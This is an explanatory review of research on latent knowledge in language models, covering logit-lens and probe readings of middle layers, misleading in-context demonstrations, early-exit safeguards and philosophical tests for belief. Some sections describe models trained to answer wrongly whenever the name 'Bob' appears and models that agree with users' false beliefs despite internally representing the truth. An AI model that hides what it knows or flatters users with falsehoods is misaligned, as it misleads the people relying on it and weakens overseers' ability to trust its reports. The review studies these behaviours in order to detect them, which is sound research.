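# Behavioral and causal tests for latent knowledge in a language model's internal representations

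## How answers are read from a model's intermediate layers

Latent knowledge is information that a language model holds internally but leaves out of its answers or contradicts in them. The model produces each word of an answer through a series of computing steps called layers. Researchers can take the numbers that a middle layer produces and extract from them an answer or a score for how true a statement is. Either result is called a reading.

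Answers read from intermediate layers are sometimes right when the model's output is wrong. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) conjectured that a model given a harmful context knows the right answer but outputs the wrong one. If so, these readings could help with eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, including what its overseers cannot observe.

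Suppose a prompt lists several statements about capital cities, each with the wrong label, such as "Paris is the capital of France" labelled "false". The prompt then asks whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. A reading from a middle layer gives "true", the correct answer, a probability of 0.9, but the model outputs "false". The model may have stored this fact and overridden it in later layers. Or the middle layers may not yet have incorporated the mislabelled examples, and the 0.9 may have little to do with anything the model has stored about Australia. A researcher would need evidence that distinguishes between these explanations before saying that the model knew the answer.

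### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks). A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through its layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Its weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same from prompt to prompt.

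Each layer first uses attention to move information from the vectors of earlier tokens to those of later ones, then passes each vector separately through a small neural network (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). Attention is carried out by many attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes a "query" from the current token's vector and a "key" from each token it can draw on, and it copies more information from tokens whose keys match the query more closely.

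Each token's vector can contain information only from that token and the ones before it. In "The city of Paris is in France.", the vector at "Paris" can't contain information from "France", but the vector at the full stop can contain information from the whole sentence, so researchers usually read the vector at the last token. The model's prediction of the next token also depends only on the last token's vector after the final layer.

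A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what that layer computes. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and point out that information stays in it unless a later layer deletes it. So in the Canberra case, "false" could end up favoured over "true" in two ways. Later layers may have removed whatever favoured "true", or they may have left it in place and added something larger in favour of "false".

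After the last layer, the model normalises the vector (rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the output matrix, $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, applies that last step too early. It takes the vector at a middle layer and decodes it as if no layers remained:

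$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

The normalisation just described is called LayerNorm. Reading a middle layer with the model's own decoder requires no training. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) show in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this amounts to running the model with every later update set to zero. Taking the model's answer from a middle layer and ignoring the later layers is called an early exit.

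For a question with two possible answers the formula reduces to something simpler. Write $w_{\text{true}}$ and $w_{\text{false}}$ for the rows of $W_U$ that belong to the tokens "true" and "false". Leaving all other tokens aside, the probability of "true" is

$$\sigma\big((w_{\text{true}} - w_{\text{false}}) \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reading of 0.9 for Canberra means that the logit for "true" exceeds the logit for "false" by about 2.2. The lens therefore measures how far the vector extends along the direction that separates these two words in the output matrix.

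The logit lens works only if middle layers encode things in the same coordinates as the last layer, and often they do not. It worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but failed on several later models. Belrose and colleagues also found it biased toward some words, so the method itself can cause a wrong reading. A newer refinement, the Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, does not assume shared coordinates. It replaces the layers after layer $\ell$ with a single matrix, which records how small changes at layer $\ell$ affect the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts. Its readings are still mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model.

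### Probes and truth directions

The other common method is to train a probe, a small classifier separate from the language model. A researcher collects statements whose truth is known, such as "The city of Paris is in France", runs each through the model, and records the last token's vector at a chosen layer. The researcher then trains the probe to classify statements as true or false from these vectors alone, without the text, and tests it on new statements. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to working out from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim they are thinking about.

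Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use the standard linear form. They subtract the average vector $\mu_\ell$ of the training statements and fit a weight vector $w_\ell$ so that

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w_\ell \cdot (h_\ell - \mu_\ell)\big)$$

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. The vector $w_\ell$ is what they call the truth direction at layer $\ell$. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, get a truth direction without any fitting: they average the vectors of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract the second average from the first. With vectors of two numbers instead of thousands, one could plot every statement as a dot on paper, and the truth direction would be an arrow from the cloud of false dots to the cloud of true ones.

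Finding a truth direction shows only that true and false statements separate along it in some set of examples. Poulis and colleagues found that the direction changes with the layer, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 32 layers, probes for simple statements about cities were almost perfect from layer 4, while probes for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" became accurate much deeper in the model. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset tested.

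A probe and the logit lens can disagree about the same layer because they look for different things. Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, applied both to Llama models, using facts about the chemical elements. Linear probes recovered properties such as atomic number well from the middle layers. But when they applied the logit lens to the prompt "The atomic number of Mg is", answer tokens such as "12" entered the top 50 candidates only in much later layers. Lei and Cooper conclude that the middle layers encode the fact before the model starts turning it into words. If they are right, failing to find an answer with the logit lens is weak evidence that the model doesn't know it. A successful probe, however, doesn't show that the model ever uses the information, because the researchers trained the probe on the right answers and it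 detects only a correlation.

### Belief, knowledge and the source of an answer

To believe something, in the ordinary sense, is to take it to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein identify two features of belief that matter for language models. A belief tends to track the facts, and it guides what the believer does. The counterpart in a model would be an internal marking of a sentence as true or false that the model then uses to compute its output. Knowledge also requires that the belief be true, and not just by luck. A pupil who marks every quiz item "true" will get "Canberra is the capital of Australia" right without knowing anything about Canberra.

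A model's answer can draw on knowledge stored in its weights during training, often called "parametric knowledge", and on context, the information in the prompt. The two can conflict, and Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that models often ignore context that contradicts what they learned in training.

Some researchers distinguish contextual from parametric knowledge by behaviour alone. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) classifies output as contextual if the prompt entails it and as parametric otherwise. This is convenient for measuring how closely a model follows its prompt, but it counts guesses and errors as knowledge along with facts. In the Canberra case, nothing in the prompt entails the right answer. If the 0.9 comes from the model at all, it comes from the weights, which contain habits as well as facts.

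### Three things called a prior

Researchers usually call such a habit a "prior", meaning an answer that the model favours before the context has had its effect. A prior is context-insensitive if it does not change even when the context bears on the truth. Researchers use "prior" for at least three different things, though, and only some of them are evidence against the model having knowledge.

A model may lean toward one label whatever the question. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no". Average accuracy can hide this, since a model that nearly always answers "yes" gets nearly all the questions right where "yes" is correct. The benchmark therefore scores a model by the lower of its accuracies on "yes" questions and "no" questions. The paper also cites a 2021 finding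 by Zhao and colleagues that, when a prompt contains worked examples, models lean toward labels that are most frequent in the examples, labels that come last, and labels that are common words.

Researchers can measure a model's lean toward a label by removing the question. *RBCorr* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to replace the question with "N/A", measure the probability each label still gets, and divide the real probabilities by these baselines. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) does much the same with an empty string or a neutral placeholder. These methods correct a model's outputs, but the arithmetic works equally well on a reading from a middle layer. Suppose that layer gives "true" 0.7 when the question is "N/A". Dividing 0.9 by 0.7 and 0.1 by 0.3, then rescaling the results to sum to one, lowers the Canberra reading from 0.9 to about 0.79. If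 the baseline were 0.9, the corrected reading would be 0.5, and the original would carry no information about Canberra.

"Prior" can also mean a bias toward words that often occur together. "Canberra" and "Australia" often appear in the same sentence, so a reading based only on this association would favour "true" both for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and for the false statement "Canberra is the largest city in Australia". Marks and Tegmark raise this worry about truth directions, using Beijing and China as their example. They also measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it. For plain statements about which country a city is in, the correlation was 0.85. When they inserted "not", it was −0.63, because the model still gave "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in".

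A cruder word statistic is plain frequency. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a single direction in the output matrix that encodes how common each token is in ordinary text. Splitting a model's final vector into a part along this direction and a remainder gives

$$p(w \mid \text{context}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{frequency}}(w)^{\lambda} \cdot L_{\text{context}}(w)$$

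where $L_{\text{context}}$ is the contribution of the remainder and $\lambda$ measures the pull of sheer frequency: full strength at 1, none at 0. Over 200 Wikipedia passages $\lambda$ fell as coherent text accumulated. It stayed high when the authors shuffled the words, and it jumped back up when they spliced in a different article halfway. So this prior gives way as soon as the context becomes informative. The measurements come from the final layer, however, and leave open how strong the pull is in the middle of the model, where the Canberra reading comes from.

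The remaining sense is the model's answer to this particular question when it is given no context. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) use the word this way in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*. They measured how much adding a context changes the probabilities of a model's answers, and averaged the change over many contexts to get a "susceptibility" score for each entity. Their test covered 122 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or official language, with 50 real and 50 made-up entities for each. Pythia-6.9B was significantly less susceptible for real entities than for made-up ones in 73 of the 122 kinds when the questions were open, and in 61 when they were yes-or-no.

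The natural explanation is that the model had learned something about the real entities and nothing about the fake ones. In that case, the answer it gives without context is stored knowledge, and its resistance to context is no reason to discount it. Du and colleagues' data cannot establish whether this explanation is correct, because the answers that resist context also tend to be those whose words appear most often near the entity in the training text. A bias toward familiar word pairs would produce the same pattern.

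The model could therefore know that Canberra is the capital even if the 0.9 reading exactly matches its no-context answer. A person who is sure of Australia's capital does not change their mind because a quiz sheet mislabels other countries, since those labels are no evidence about Australia. A credible report that the government had moved to Melbourne would be evidence, and a reading that stayed at 0.9 after that report would be much harder to call knowledge.

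## When middle layers are right and the output is wrong

The Canberra prompt is a small version of an experiment that Halawi and colleagues ran on eleven language models. The models had to classify short texts, for example film reviews as positive or negative, or news articles by topic. Each prompt contained up to 40 worked examples, called demonstrations, followed by a new text to label. The experiment compared two main kinds of prompt across 14 datasets. In one, every demonstration had its correct label. The other used "permuted labels", which were shifted in a cycle so that every text of the same class in a prompt got the same wrong label. For example, all the sports articles might be labelled "business" and all the business articles "science".

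### Accuracy layer by layer

Halawi and colleagues corrected for any bias the model had toward one label. With two labels, they counted an answer as right if the correct label got a higher probability than its median over the whole dataset. A general bias toward "positive" therefore can't explain their results.

GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, was 28 points less accurate after 40 demonstrations with permuted labels than after 40 with correct labels. Its errors followed the demonstrations. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the particular wrong label that the demonstrations prescribed about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as it did with no demonstrations.

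"Overthinking the Truth" then decoded every layer with the logit lens. In the early layers, accuracy was similar for prompts with correct labels and prompts with permuted labels. On all but two datasets, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14, after which accuracy kept rising with correct labels and fell with permuted ones. They diverged at about layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B and somewhere between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B. The paper calls the late decline "overthinking" because stopping at a middle layer gives better answers than running the whole model.

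To locate the cause, they removed different parts of GPT-J after layer 16 and measured average accuracy again:

| GPT-J | Correct labels | Permuted labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 65.5% | 37.4% | 28.1 points |
| All late layers removed | 64.0% | 47.7% | 16.3 points |
| Only late attention heads removed | 64.5% | 47.6% | 16.9 points |
| Only late feed-forward networks removed | 65.8% | 38.0% | 27.9 points |

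Removing the feed-forward networks, which follow attention in each layer, changed almost nothing, so the late attention heads cause nearly all of the error.

Removing the late layers raises accuracy by about 10 points under permuted labels and lowers it by 1.5 under correct ones. But the gap between the prompts only falls from 28.1 points to 16.3, so 58% of it is already there at layer 16. The wrong labels have therefore affected the earlier reading too, which makes sense if they start to take effect at layer 13 or 14. A reading free of their influence has to come from before that point, where accuracy tends to be lower even with correct labels.

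GPT-J is also the clearest case in the study. Removing late layers raised accuracy by only 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, where each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. On the film reviews, ten of the 15 prompt formats produced the rise and fall.

Halawi and colleagues also plot accuracy across the layers with no demonstrations in the prompt. This comparison matters most for interpreting the 47.7%, because it shows how accurate a layer can be using only the new text and the label words. If a middle layer does no better under permuted labels than with no demonstrations, its accuracy doesn't show that any correct information survived the misleading context.

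Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of misinformation, because wrong demonstrations still teach a model which labels are available and what format to answer in. In the same experiments, the gap between prompts opened as the model learned the set of labels. Stopping at the layer of the split also improved accuracy on most datasets even when the demonstrations were correct, so some of the benefit of stopping early has nothing to do with misinformation.

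### The heads that copy wrong labels

Suppose the demonstrations label tomatoes, garlic and kale as "sport", and the new item is "beet". A head that looks back from "beet" to the labels of earlier vegetables, and copies them, will push the model toward "sport". Halawi and colleagues call such heads false induction heads. They searched for them with a score that is high when a head $h$ draws on the labels of items from the same class as the new item $x$:

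$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\ \text{same class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{\#\text{labels} - 1} \sum_{i:\ \text{other class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$$

Here $\text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ is the head's attention to the label of demonstration $i$. Scores were low in early layers and rose around the layer where accuracy splits.

The five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, were chosen using only a toy dataset of vegetables, sports and animals. Setting their output to zero on the 14 real datasets shrank the gap between correct and permuted prompts by 38.9% on average and lowered accuracy with correct labels by 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely reduced the gap. The five chosen heads also raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the right one, while the difference for random sets of heads averaged close to zero.

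This is good evidence about how the wrong labels reach the output, but much weaker evidence that the model knew the answer. Removing the heads that carry the labels leaves a model closer to one that never saw them, so its accuracy would recover whether the remaining answer came from knowledge or habit. The paper's tentative explanation of the timing favours habit, since it suggests that the model may not encode whether a demonstration is correct until after the layer of the split. If so, earlier layers give better answers because they don't yet have any misinformation to copy.

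GPT-J dates from 2021, but newer models make the same kind of error. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested each of six models only on questions it had answered correctly without context. When a false passage supported a wrong answer, the models gave that answer 75% of the time, compared with 29% when the passage was true but did not apply to the question. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues gave models demonstrations that consistently followed a pseudoscientific rule. Among answers that matched either reality or the rule, 55% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 14% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's matched reality. Both studies measured only outputs, so they show that models abandon answers they can otherwise give, but not what happens inside the models.

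### Models trained to err on cue

Nobody can be sure what a natural model knows or why it gives a wrong answer. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training models to make specific errors. They fine-tuned (trained further) eight open models separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" but makes a systematic mistake when it contains "Bob". On addition questions with "Bob" in the prompt, for example, the model accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so it answers "True" to "37 + 15 = 62".

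The researchers train a linear probe to separate true from false on Alice's prompts, then apply it unchanged to Bob's. The probe could have learned to detect either the right answer or the model's answer, because the two are the same on Alice's prompts. They differ on Bob's, so the probe's scores there show which one it detects.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance the probe recovers:

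$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling comes from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. Both probes use the final layer.

The best method compares the model's activations when each of the two possible answers follows the question, and it recovered 89% of the gap. A harder test trained the probe only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and scored it on the hardest quarter of Bob's, to imitate a situation in which people can check the easy answers but need help with the hard ones. The probe reached 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and so recovered about three quarters of the gap. The share recovered was 92% for questions about which hemisphere a city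 is in and 40% for science questions. The measure is uninformative for capital cities because the models hardly learned Bob's mistake, which leaves the floor and ceiling almost equal.

Probes trained on Alice's prompts worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, they sometimes predicted Bob's wrong output instead of the truth. But a new probe trained to predict the correct answer from the final layer on Bob's prompts scored 0.86 on the hard questions, almost the same as on Alice's. So the late layers in these models did not delete the right answer from the residual stream, though they sometimes changed how a probe had to read it.

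Mallen and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, and the result complicates the claim that the output hides what the model knows. Probes trained to detect Bob's answers in Bob's prompts also detected them in Alice's prompts, where the model answers correctly. If finding the right answer inside a model that errs shows that it knows the truth, then finding the wrong answer inside a model that answers correctly should show that it believes a falsehood. It seems more sensible to say that a quirky model computes both answers whichever name is in the prompt, and that the name determines which one it outputs. On this view, detecting an answer with a probe shows that the model computed it, but doesn't settle whether the model takes it to be true.

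Fine-tuning taught the models both sets of answers, which also limits how far the result generalizes. The researchers changed the models as little as they could, but they think the training probably overwrote some of the original circuitry. When they retrained all the weights instead of making a small adjustment, the best method's recovery on the hard test fell from 76% to 69%. They also doubt that an ordinary model keeps a readable record, in every context, of what each person it has read about would say.

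They tried a second approach that does not need the right answer. It flags prompts whose activations look unusual compared with those on Alice's easy prompts, and it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. In a follow-up, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many such detectors and found none that worked across all models and tasks.

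### Early exit as a safeguard against bad context

If late layers absorb the misinformation, a developer could take the model's answer from an earlier layer. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method with a statistical guarantee. The model decodes an answer at each layer and stops as soon as its top probability reaches a threshold $\lambda$. If no layer reaches the threshold, the method discards the context and uses the full model's answer to the question alone.

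The threshold comes from questions with known answers, half with helpful contexts and half with harmful ones. For each question the authors calculate

$$\ell_c = \ell(\text{answer with context}) - \ell(\text{answer without context})$$

where $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The result is 1 if the context spoiled a right answer, −1 if it repaired a wrong one, and 0 if it made no difference. A procedure called Learn then Test picks a threshold at which, with high probability, the average of $\ell_c$ on new questions stays below a limit $\epsilon$ that the user sets. The procedure only accepts losses between 0 and 1. Earlier work dealt with this by counting every negative value as 0, which threw away the benefit of good contexts. Wynn and colleagues rescale instead, using $(\ell_c + 1)/2$ and $(\epsilon + 1)/2$. With a limit of 5 points, this let the model stop much sooner,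 after 53% fewer layers on average than with the older method.

The method kept average harm within its limit on eight classification tasks with four Llama models, and on reading comprehension with an older model, T5-Large. The guarantee covers only the average. Suppose good contexts cut the error rate by 10 points and bad ones raise it by 15. With equal numbers of each, the average harm is 2.5 points, which is under a 5-point limit, but the error rate with bad contexts is still 15 points higher. Wynn and colleagues confirm that harmful contexts on their own can exceed the limit.

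The method succeeds if the model does about as well as it would have done with no context. A middle layer that hasn't yet absorbed the context would meet that standard without having any latent knowledge. The fallback illustrates this, since it reruns the question without the context. In the reading test, the method fell back on 3.0% of misleading questions and 0.9% of answerable ones. On the misleading questions where it fell back, the no-context answer beat the early-exit answer 71% of the time. The method also had to forbid exits in the first half of the layers, because models were often confident there and wrong. High confidence at an intermediate layer is therefore a poor sign of knowledge by itself.

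One detail of the set-up does count against the simplest version of this account. The authors suspected that models had memorised the datasets, so they replaced the labels with arbitrary words and explained them in the prompt: output "river" for world news, "stone" for sports, and so on. Nothing in ordinary text links world news to "river". An intermediate layer that gets these questions right must already have used the instruction, even if the wrong demonstrations have not had their full effect. Halawi and colleagues tried something similar with film reviews, using "A" and "B" as labels without saying what they meant, and there early exit did no better than chance. So the context need not arrive all at once. A middle layer may have taken in one part of a prompt and not another. (Two of the four Llama models had extra training to improve their intermediate predictions, so ordinary models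 may show this less clearly.)

### Three explanations

The same results fit at least three explanations of the Canberra prompt, which differ over what the middle-layer reading is or what the final "false" means.

#### The model knows and is overruled

On this account, the model retrieves the fact that Canberra is the capital, and late heads then copy "false" from the mislabelled examples. Halawi and colleagues conjectured something similar. The account predicts that the middle-layer reading depends on facts about Australia and that the model would use it if the copying heads were disabled.

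Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found supporting evidence in models that agree with a user's false beliefs. In twelve open models, many of the same attention heads were active when the model judged an isolated false claim and when a user pressed it to accept one. Silencing these heads in the small model Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy on factual statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%, so ignorance does not explain the extra agreement.

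The evidence on timing is less clear. Pandey compared cases where the model resisted the user with cases where it gave in, and measured how much the two differed at each layer. In Gemma-2-2B the difference peaked in the middle layers at more than twice its final size. Mistral-7B showed a weaker peak close to the end, and Llama-3.1-70B showed no earlier peak. Since the measure compares two groups of cases, a peak doesn't establish that the right answer was present in the cases where the model gave in.

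The wrong answer does not always take over late. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) examined 134 false premises that Qwen3.5-9B corrects when they stand alone but goes along with when they are part of a routine task. The model's activations in the two situations differed most clearly in layers 11 to 23, and the difference largely persisted to the end. Someone reading those middle layers for an uncorrupted answer would already find the compliant one. Li and colleagues found neurons in the last few layers of Qwen3-4B that favour the false rule, but they searched only the last third of the model, so their result can't show that the context acts only late.

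#### The middle layers hold an answer from before the context took effect

On this account, the 0.9 for Canberra is only a prior, and it is right because common associations are often right. If so, middle layers should be wrong whenever the prior is wrong and the later words correct it.

Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, found just that. Deng used pairs of short contexts, $a$ and $b$, that differ only in a word such as "not", so that the right answer flips. At each layer Deng took the logit of one candidate answer minus the logit of the other, and then compared the two contexts:

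$$D(\ell) = m_a(\ell) - m_b(\ell), \qquad m(\ell) = \text{logit}_\ell(t_{\text{pos}}) - \text{logit}_\ell(t_{\text{neg}})$$

Anything that does not depend on the changed word, such as how common each answer is, cancels out. In the middle layers, the sign of $D$ was often the opposite of its final sign, meaning that the model leaned toward the wrong answer and late layers corrected it. Deng tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about who did what to whom. Switching off the contribution of the last 15% of layers flipped 29% of the answers with the largest mid-layer errors, compared with 3% of those with the smallest. Early exit would make answers that late layers had corrected worse. Using a middle layer helps when later layers add bad information and hurts when they add good information, so middle layers are not more truthful in general.

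Deng also warns against relying on the logit lens alone. In Llama-3-8B, the lens gave an average mid-layer error of 0.72, but the error was only 0.023 when Deng moved the middle-layer vector into a neutral prompt and measured the model's output.

Tests on ordinary questions, without misleading context, don't reveal many hidden right answers either. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four open models 2,256 factual questions and averaged the internal vectors of all questions that got the same answer. Late in the network, a new question's vector was closest to the average for the model's own answer in 86% to 94% of cases. When the questions were grouped by correct answer instead, the closest average matched the correct answer in only 61% to 75% of cases. Much of that accuracy is expected, because the models answered 48% to 67% of the questions correctly.

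Rana calls the exceptions near misses. In the three larger models, 52% to 60% of wrong answers were to questions that the model got right in multiple choice. In these cases, the vector was already close to the right answer's average at the layer where answers first become readable, roughly 50% to 70% of the way through the model. But the output probabilities identified the near misses about equally well, so on this test the middle layers added little information beyond the final layer's.

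#### The context changed the task

A person who saw a page with every true statement marked "false" might conclude that the words had swapped meanings for this exercise. They would then mark the Canberra statement "false" without believing anything untrue about Australia. On this account, the answer follows a new labelling convention and is not an error.

Some researchers treat the same behaviour this way. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) gives models flipped labels and counts adopting them as success. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also treats flipped sentiment labels as a mapping to learn, and reports that the model needs many more examples to learn it than to take on a persona. The issue also arises with the quirky models, because four of the 12 datasets ask questions of the form "Does Bob think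 that...?", and the wrong answer is then an accurate report of what Bob thinks.

Halawi and colleagues rejected this explanation because of their "A" and "B" test. They argued that if models only learned a relabelling, arbitrary labels should give the same layer-by-layer results as permuted ones, and they did not. But this difference doesn't rule out relabelling. A model could first classify the review using the ordinary meanings of "positive" and "negative" and then swap the labels in later layers. Its middle layers would then do better than chance with the real words and no better than chance with "A" and "B", which is what Halawi and colleagues found.

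Other figures are harder to explain as a complete change of convention. Randomly assigned labels contain no convention to learn, yet 40 demonstrations with such labels lowered GPT-J's score by 15 points, about half the loss from permuted labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on film reviews with two labels. Its accuracy was 90.4% without demonstrations and 47.4% after eight demonstrations with inverted labels. A model that had fully adopted the swap would have scored close to zero. Instead, its answers matched the old meanings about as often as the new ones, which looks more like two competing influences, or uncertainty about which convention applies.

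### Observations that would separate them

Overruled knowledge and an early prior both predict a correct reading in the middle layers, so another correct reading doesn't help distinguish them. A researcher could test whether a layer has already taken in the wrong labels by training a probe on the same vector to detect whether the demonstrations were mislabelled. If the probe succeeds where the reading for Canberra is still right, the answer has held up with the misinformation present. If it fails, the layer may just be too early. GPT-J at layer 16 falls between these cases, since the wrong labels had already lowered its accuracy by 16 points. A credible report that the government had moved to Melbourne would be a sharper test, since the middle-layer answer should change in response only if it reflects knowledge.

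A researcher can test whether mislabelled examples override a model's knowledge or change the task by keeping the examples and stating what the labels mean. The prompt could add that some of the answers above are mistakes and that "true" has its usual meaning. If the model had only adopted a different labelling convention, it should now answer correctly. If attention heads are copying labels despite the clarification, errors should persist. Wynn and colleagues ran a similar test, in which the instructions defined each label and wrong demonstrations still lowered accuracy in the late layers. That result favours copying, although the model may also have treated the examples as a correction to the instructions.

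An early prior and a changed task are compatible, since one is about the middle-layer reading and the other about the output. Testing whether the output depends on the middle layer's answer can separate them. To apply a swapped convention, a model has to identify the Canberra statement as true before it can output "false". An intervention that shifted the middle-layer representation from true to false should then change the output to "true". If later layers did not use an early lean, the intervention would not have this effect, and if they simply added to it, the intervention would push the output toward "false".

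This reversal would not rule out overruled knowledge, because which labels the heads found by Halawi and colleagues copy also depends on the class of the new item. On either account, the model would have to classify the item correctly before it could consistently give the wrong answer. GPT-J's growing preference for the prescribed wrong label hints at this, although with vegetables, resemblance to the earlier items might be enough to produce it. Resemblance would be a harder explanation to defend with statements about capitals. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" look almost the same, so a model that reliably gave them opposite wrong labels would have to be telling the true one from the false one somehow.

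## Philosophical standards for calling a representation a belief or knowledge

A model could distinguish true statements about capitals from false ones without believing any of them. A thermometer carries information about temperature, and smoke carries information about fire, but neither has beliefs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects the idea of carrying information with probes, since a successful probe shows that a model's activations carry information about something. Philosophers disagree about what else belief and knowledge require, and each answer suggests a way to test a probe's reading.

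### Carrying information and believing

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue that reliably naming the capital of France isn't enough to show that a model has beliefs. Knowing involves believing, but reliable answers don't establish that the model knows the capital. People can learn facts from a dictionary, or learn which animals passed by from tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. Similarly, a probe that gives 0.9 for Canberra lets a researcher learn something from the model but doesn't show whether the model believes it.

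Hofweber and colleagues hold that a state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that one is a head chef. If a model has only learned to predict text, its internal states are correct insofar as they help it do so. A false picture of the world might even help it predict text well because it is simpler than the true one. Hofweber and colleagues think that further training can make truth a standard for the model's states if human raters reward truthful answers. Connecting the model to a camera or training it on text selected for its truth might also do this.

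GPT-J had no such further training. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, it has no beliefs, and its middle layers can't contain overruled knowledge, however accurate they are. Herrmann and Levinstein think such arguments confuse a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution favoured humans who reproduced, and humans came to track the truth in some areas anyway. Similarly, a model might track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

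The two sides partly mean different things by belief. For Hofweber and colleagues, it matters whether someone chose the training text because it was true or the text just happened to be true. The text and the resulting weights could be identical in both cases, and then no measurement of activations would distinguish the model that might have beliefs from the one that doesn't. Tests on activations can therefore address belief only in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, which depends on what a representation does inside the model and how well researchers can interpret it.

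### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. If the readings are degrees of belief, a researcher can score them with a rule such as the Brier score, which gives a reading of $x$ a penalty of $(1-x)^2$ on a true statement and $x^2$ on a false one. A reading of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.01 for "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and 0.81 for "Sydney is the capital of Australia". Accuracy is required because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. If the supposed beliefs were mostly false, something else would have to explain its success. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, which they admit is philosophically more appealing, but it is hard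 to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after being trained on much of the internet.

A probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that it has found a belief. Researchers have to measure accuracy on settled questions, where the true statements are also the ones that scientists accept and that are easy to verify online, so a probe for any of these properties would get the same score.

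Coherence requires readings to fit together. If a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and the method should also work on compound statements built with words like "and". Theories of rational belief generally require all this, and without it nobody could say which of two conflicting readings was the model's view. Researchers can also check coherence where they don't know the answer. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but exactly one is right. Coherence alone can't identify the model's beliefs, because too many other things are coherent, including what most Westerners believe. Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes built on accuracy or coherence alone failed on negated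 sentences.

Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Researchers most want to use probes on questions they can't answer themselves, and they can trust a probe on those questions only if it generalizes from the ones they used to train it.

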